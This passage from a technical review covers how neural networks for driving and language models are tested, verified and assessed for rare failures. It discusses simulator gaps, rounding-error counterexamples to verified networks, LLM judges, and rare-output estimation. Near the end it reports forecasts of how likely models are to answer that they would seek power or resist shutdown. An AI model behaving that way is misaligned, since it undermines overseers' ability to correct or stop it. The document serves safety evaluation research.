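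| | Passed online | Failed online |
|---|---|---|
| Passed offline | 44 | 150 |
| Failed offline | 2 | 74 |

Offline testing caught only 74 of the 224 online failures, because small errors add up. In one scenario, the steering error was always below 1 degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre. A car moving at 30 kilometres per hour with its heading off by one degree drifts sideways by 15 centimetres per second, so without correction it would be 1.5 metres off after about ten seconds. In the offline test, the next image comes from a car still in the right place, so the drift never appears.

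The opposite case, an offline error that does no harm online, occurred only twice in 270 tests. Both errors were just above the limit, and each time the road ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail.

A steering network acts directly on the wheels, so its errors may be harder to correct than those of an object detector. A detector's output passes through tracking and planning software, which can keep track of a stop sign that the detector briefly misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tests three published attacks that hide objects from detectors, using four detectors within a complete driving system, and identifies limitations that keep such attacks from strongly affecting the whole system. Offline testing of detectors can therefore report failures that have little effect on the driving system, as well as miss failures that matter.

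This threat is most serious for formal verification, which often has to analyse the network alone. It also affects accuracy estimates from labelled images, such as those of DeepEST. The direct remedy is to test or verify the closed loop, but in the experiments of Ul Haq and colleagues each online scenario took up to half an hour to simulate. They therefore looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which offline testing would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted agreement between offline and online verdicts with more than 71% accuracy. The most accurate rule predicted disagreement, because for one network the verdicts differed in about 95% of scenarios on curved roads.

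### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked simulation results with a real car. They scanned part of a test facility in California and built a copy of it in the simulator LGSVL. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Apollo, had to turn right while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

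About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests for the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road:

| Tests chosen in simulation | Runs on the track | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 unsafe | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 safe, but close to unsafe ones | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 clearly safe | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The unsafe verdict held in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), one of which ended with the car hitting the dummy, and the safe verdict held in 14 of 15 (93.3%). With so few runs, the Wilson intervals are wide, at 31% to 86% for unsafe verdicts and 70% to 99% for safe ones. Even these are probably too narrow, because the runs repeat only seven tests.

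Only one test that was safe in simulation turned out to be unsafe on the track. Its smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. The simulated distance was larger than in one of the "clearly safe" tests. The researchers had nevertheless classed the test as marginal because tests with similar settings had failed, and in this case those failures were a better warning than the simulated distance.

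A developer can live with these error rates. Five real failures in eight runs is a good yield when only 2% of simulated tests fail, and confirming the failures on the track removes the false alarms. An estimate of the failure probability suffers more, because it depends on safe verdicts too:

P_track = 0.02 × (share of unsafe verdicts that hold) + 0.98 × (share of safe verdicts that do not)

With 5/8 and 1/15, this gives about 8%, four times the simulated value, and most of it comes from tests judged safe in simulation. The 1/15 is probably too high because the researchers picked tests close to failures. But the five passing runs of clearly safe tests are too few to replace it, since they are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. The gap between simulation and reality therefore harms statistical sampling most.

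More track runs would narrow the uncertainty, but they take a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. Even across five runs of the same test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand.

Simulated images are another source of error. Ul Haq and colleagues compared their three steering networks on real video and on simulated sequences with similar roads and steering angles. For two of the networks, the average error on the two kinds of images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in over 95% of cases, but for the third this was true in only 66%. They conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute. But 2.5 degrees is also the most error they allow for an offline pass, so a smaller difference could still change the result.

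### Rounding errors in proofs

Verifiers usually model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps eight significant digits. If it adds 0.00000004 to 1 three times in a row, it rounds back to 1 each time. If it adds the three small numbers first, it gets 0.00000012, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0000001. Two programs that add in different orders can therefore compute slightly different outputs from the same network and image.

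Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to find counterexamples to properties that a complete verifier had declared true. The verifier, MIPVerify, uses mixed-integer programming. The attack has three steps:

1. It darkens an image until the verifier only just declares the network robust around it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would change the verdict.
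2. It uses the verifier to find the altered image, within the permitted pixel changes, for which the network comes closest to a wrong answer.
3. It makes tiny random changes to that image, runs the actual network each time, and keeps changes that bring a wrong answer closer.

The attack found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases, which covered two small classifiers, 32 images for each and five ways of computing each classifier's output. The Winograd method, the fastest of the five, has larger rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the 82. All of these counterexamples involve artificially darkened images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports others for unaltered test images.

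This problem mainly affects formal verification, because searches and random samples run the real program, including its rounding. It matters most when an attacker can choose the input, since ordinary inputs seldom land so close to the boundary. For the example network, shifting the threshold by 0.0001 barely changed the failing area.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving robustness for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999, because nobody knows in advance whether the rounding error is smaller than the gap, and some networks magnify the error. Looser verifiers have some accidental protection. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so the attack had no false proof to exploit. When Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they could get a false proof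 from CROWN as well.

A reliable solution is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as some verifiers do. The proof then holds only for the ways of running the network that the analysis covers, so switching to a faster method or a different chip may require a new proof. Another solution is to restrict the network to a small set of values, so that rounding errors cannot affect the result. Verifiers for networks with binary values are both sound and complete, but researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

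### Wrong equations and wrong requirements

A proof about a closed loop depends on the equations of motion. In the lane example, where the controller halves the car's distance from the centre at each step, the zonotope bound of 0.75 metres was 0.25 metres below the barrier certificate's limit. The proof therefore remains valid if wind or worn tyres push the car up to 0.25 metres further per step than the equations predict. A steady push of 1.1 metres per step would leave the car 2.2 metres from the centre, outside its lane, even though the proof is correct for the original equations.

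Engineers who know how large such disturbances are can include them in the proof. If the difference between the model and the real system has a known limit, they can also tighten a requirement to allow for it, and a proof of the tightened requirement in the model then also holds for the real system. Fremont and colleagues measured the difference between their simulator and the real car with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two trajectories in space or time. A deviation of one metre at a single point, or a delay of one second throughout, counts as 1. For four track runs, the average difference from the matching simulations was between 5 and 11. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. Repeated simulations of the same test also differed from one another, by about 1 to 4 on average.

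The conditions of a proof can also be too narrow, as with the MountainCar controller, whose proof covered only a car that starts at rest.

The requirement may not describe what people mean by safe. The 2.5-metre rule on the test track uses the distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but only 0.95 metres from its side. If we ignore the pedestrian's width, someone 2.6 metres in front of the centre counts as safe despite being half a metre from the bumper, while someone 2.4 metres to the side counts as unsafe despite having almost 1.5 metres of space. When Fremont and colleagues examined the unsafe runs individually, they found that some were not even near-collisions. They plan to measure between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian instead.

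A wrong requirement affects all three approaches, because each uses it to define failure. The mistake is hardest to notice after a successful proof, because the proof produces no failing run to inspect. When there is a failing run, a tester can watch it and see that nothing dangerous happened.

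## How far do these methods carry over to language models?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it fits next. A program then takes the token with the highest score, or draws one at random in a way that favours high scores, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots and voice assistants built on such models fail on some requests, just as a driving system fails in some scenarios. But text differs from speeds and distances in ways that affect all three approaches.

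Text is discrete, so searches that take small steps and proofs that cover a box of inputs have no direct equivalent for text. A tester can raise a car's speed slightly and expect the margin to change slightly, but no request lies halfway between "turn the light on" and "turn the light off", and changing one word reverses the meaning.

The same request can also get different answers, because the program may draw tokens at random. Each request x then has its own failure probability p(x), and P_fail is the average of p(x) over the requests users send.

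There is no agreed distribution of those requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that users find new applications for new models, and that people who want to misuse a model adapt their requests to it. Developers who assume that future requests will resemble past ones may therefore be wrong.

The requirement is also vague, because "give no harmful answers" is not a formula in the way that "keep at least 1.5 metres away" is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts and counted failures in three ways: only harmful answers, harmful answers plus all other non-refusals, or both of these plus gibberish. The relative failure rates and the number of incidents predicted for a given volume of use both varied with the definition of failure.

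### Searching for requests that fail

The search in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* gets around the discreteness of text by working on a description of each request instead of its words. For an in-car assistant that recommends places to go, it works as follows:

1. The program draws 20 random combinations of features. Some features describe content, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating. Others describe style, such as politeness, or small disturbances, such as filler words.
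2. A language model turns each combination into a request, for instance "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
3. The assistant answers, and the program scores the answer.
4. The program measures how far each request is from an archive of earlier failures. It compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
5. Crossover and mutation produce new combinations, for example by swapping the cuisines of two requests. The program also replaces some of the worst combinations with random new ones, and returns to step 2 until two hours have passed.

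The archive and the replacement step come from DeepJanus. A "greedy" version draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

The researchers used five test systems. In the first, six language models received unsafe requests, and an unsafe answer counted as a failure. Two other systems were assistants that recommend venues, and the last two controlled car functions such as windows, lights and heating. Each of these pairs had one open-source program and one industrial system from BMW. They also varied the language model inside each assistant, for 18 configurations in total. They ran each method six times per configuration, with about 900 tests per run.

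The table compares the greedy version with random sampling and with combinatorial testing, which is designed to cover every combination of values for any four features. The failure counts are averages over models and runs.

| System | Failures, diversified search | Failures, combinatorial | Failures, random | Coverage, diversified search | Coverage, combinatorial | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
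| Unsafe requests | 120 | 83 | 77 | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Venues, open-source | 91 | 48 | 50 | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Venues, BMW | 147 | 122 | 125 | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 50 | 57 | 25 | 50% | 28% | 54% |
| Car control, BMW | 147 | 138 | 144 | 96% | 95% | 96% |

On three systems, the diversified search found at least one and a half times as many failures as random sampling, but on BMW's car control it found practically no more. The diversified search had an average coverage of 78%, the same as random sampling. An earlier version of the search, without the diversity objective, found even more failures on at least four of the systems (207 on the unsafe requests, for example), but its average coverage was only 72%. In valet parking, too, a search that converged on the worst failures covered the rest poorly.

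Coverage here measures how many kinds of failure a method found, not the distance to a grid of known failures. The researchers pooled the failures from all the methods and grouped similar ones into clusters. They then drew the same number of failures from each method and counted the clusters represented in each sample. Equal samples make the comparison fair per failure, but they give a method no credit for finding more failures. An engineer who keeps all 120 failures from the search may therefore see more kinds of failure than the table shows. A kind of failure that every method missed forms no cluster, so it doesn't lower any method's score.

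### When the judge is also a model

In step 3, another language model scores the answer's quality. The researchers compared the verdicts of this judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human verdicts. It reached an F1 score of 0.79 on unsafe answers, 0.71 on venue recommendations and 0.96 on car control. If false alarms and missed failures are equally common, a score of 0.79 means 21% of the judge's alarms are false and it misses 21% of the failures.

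People don't always agree on the right verdict either. Ten participants from BMW rated 30 answers from a venue assistant. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.69 on whether the answer offered a next step, 0.62 on whether it was relevant, and only 0.43 on whether it was direct enough. The pass mark is also partly a choice. An answer failed if it scored below 0.75, halfway between the scores for a borderline answer and a perfect one.

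A judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If half of all answers are bad, 95% of the answers it flags are bad. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers are, and the estimated failure rate is 5.1%, about fifty times too high. Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if the tester knows their rate very precisely. If the tester assumes 5% but the true rate is 4.9%, the corrected estimate falls below zero. A search looks for low scores, so it may also collect good answers that the judge scored low by mistake.

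Car control allows a firmer check because the program can compare the state the user asked for with the car's state afterwards, without a judge. The generated request must still express what the features prescribe. In trials, 93.5% of the venue requests and 96% of the car requests were valid.

A BMW expert who reviewed failures of the company's car-control system considered all the types realistic. In one clear case, the system refused to "kill the fan", probably because it treated "kill" as a threat. Another type is less convincing. One request was to "turn" the headlights and two reading lights, without the word "on" or "off". The correct response under the test was to switch them on, but the system left them off.

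### Estimating the probability of a rare token

If 3,000 random requests produce no failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on P_fail with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion requests could still produce a million failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) look for better estimates in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They don't need a judge because they estimate the probability that the model's next token is a particular target token, which a program can check exactly.

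Wu and Hilton used small transformers with one, two or four layers. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so an input either produced the target token or didn't. To find the true probabilities, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 targets per distribution with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,500 times per target. In that many random inputs, even the most common of these targets would appear less than once on average.

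Two of the methods use importance sampling. One keeps the tokens independent and favours those that tend to raise the target's score. The other looks at the whole input x and uses the proposal

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp( M(x) / T )

where M(x) is the target's score and T controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. It can pick up combinations of tokens that raise the score only together.

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability without finding any input that produces the target. On the example network, the idea is to pair every speed with every fog density from 100 random scenarios, which gives 10,000 pairs. Under the density 4(1 − x1)(1 − x2), speed and fog are independent, so the share of failing pairs is a good estimate of P_fail. If real drivers slowed down in fog, many pairs of high speed and thick fog would never occur, and the estimate would be too high.

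Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies this idea to activations, the numbers the model computes just before its final scores. It splits each run's activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,500 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. The result may be wrong because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

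Wu and Hilton measured errors by

P/Q − ln(P/Q) − 1

where P is the true probability and Q the estimate. The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table shows the average over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
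| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole input | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, but its estimates were still rough. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low. QLD still did worse even with many more runs, which suggests that its independence assumption is its main weakness.

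Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

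The ranking depends on how the comparison treats estimates of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer would not have those probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also adapt multilevel splitting to activations, which are continuous and so can be changed in small steps.

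On the same benchmark, both importance sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest targets. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate.

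Even the "true" values are uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs contain about four hits, so the standard error is 48% of the estimate. Splitting also samples from a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any text. They call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

Both studies concern single tokens and random strings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling on whole answers to estimate how likely a model is to give a bad answer to a fixed request, with a modified copy of the model as the proposal. For flattery and invented facts in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The paper also checks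 estimates from 500 answers against plain sampling estimates from 10,000. A stronger modification produces more bad answers but makes the copy less like the original.

The proposal can also miss some kinds of failure, as the example network's did when it covered only one corner. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can then collapse even though the proposal produces more failures overall.

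### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ask how bad the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than its developers can test. They first estimate p(x), the probability that request x produces a bad answer, for every request in a test set, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers. A request that produces no bad answer in one try may still have a p(x) of 1%.

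Their forecast uses a regularity in the highest values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln p for the riskiest request often shrinks by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose that the highest p(x) is typically 0.001 among 100 requests and 0.01 among 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, by a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues the pattern:

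| Number of requests | −ln p | Highest p(x) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | forecast |

The actual method fits a straight line to the ten highest values, after taking logarithms, instead of using two points.

In the main experiment, models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues predicted the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from 100 to 1,000 test requests. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the values:

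| | Extrapolation from the ten highest | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. But 72% of the extrapolated forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been wrong by several powers of ten. With 900 test requests and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

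These forecasts mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. The method also predicted whether the highest p(x) would exceed one half, and was correct in 75% of cases.

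The same approach worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist a shutdown. The inputs were 100,000 instructions a developer might give the model, and the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues note that such answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended use.

Even if no request has a high p(x), the overall risk can be large. The chance of at least one bad answer to n requests is

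1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

With 500,000 requests and a p(x) of one in 100,000 for each, it is more than 99%.

The forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven language models, the forecast underestimated the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The study shows mathematically that the forecast can be much too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment.

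The example network has such an input. Among 100 scenarios drawn uniformly from the square, there is an 88% chance that none lies in the small failure region. In that case, the worst margins come mostly from fast driving in thick fog, and extrapolating from them cannot reveal a failure at a standstill in clear air. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* addresses this by training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did.

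### Proofs about small transformers

Text has one advantage for proofs. Because it is discrete, the number of inputs of a given length is finite, and running a model on all of them would prove what it does at that length. But Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, too many to run.

The usual property checked for images is that small pixel changes leave the answer unchanged. This is hard to transfer to text because changing one word can change the correct answer. The proofs about small vision transformers in the verification competition establish only the image property, for images close to a given photograph.

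*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of single-layer transformers that should output the largest number in a list of K numbers. Accuracy is the share of lists for which the output is correct, so if a proof guarantees 95% accuracy, P_fail is at most 5% under the distribution used in the proof. This limit is certain, whereas the 3/n rule gives a limit with a stated confidence, but the proof doesn't identify which lists fail.

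Trying every list works only for short ones. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four, but about 10³⁶ lists of twenty. Gross and colleagues shorten the proof by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. For example, the network might pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof can then bound how much attention goes to smaller numbers and how far the copying can go wrong, without running every list.

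*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The paper also lists later studies that use this method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes proofs shorter, but they could not significantly shorten the part about copying. Their transformers also lack the layers between attention steps that ordinary language models have. The main obstacle to larger networks is small errors that follow no pattern the explanation covers. A proof has to assume that all of these errors push the output in the worst direction at once, so the bound loosens as they accumulate. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming typical errors instead, which might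 give useful estimates for larger models. But the result would no longer be a proof because, as with QLD, it would depend on an assumption about how the errors combine.
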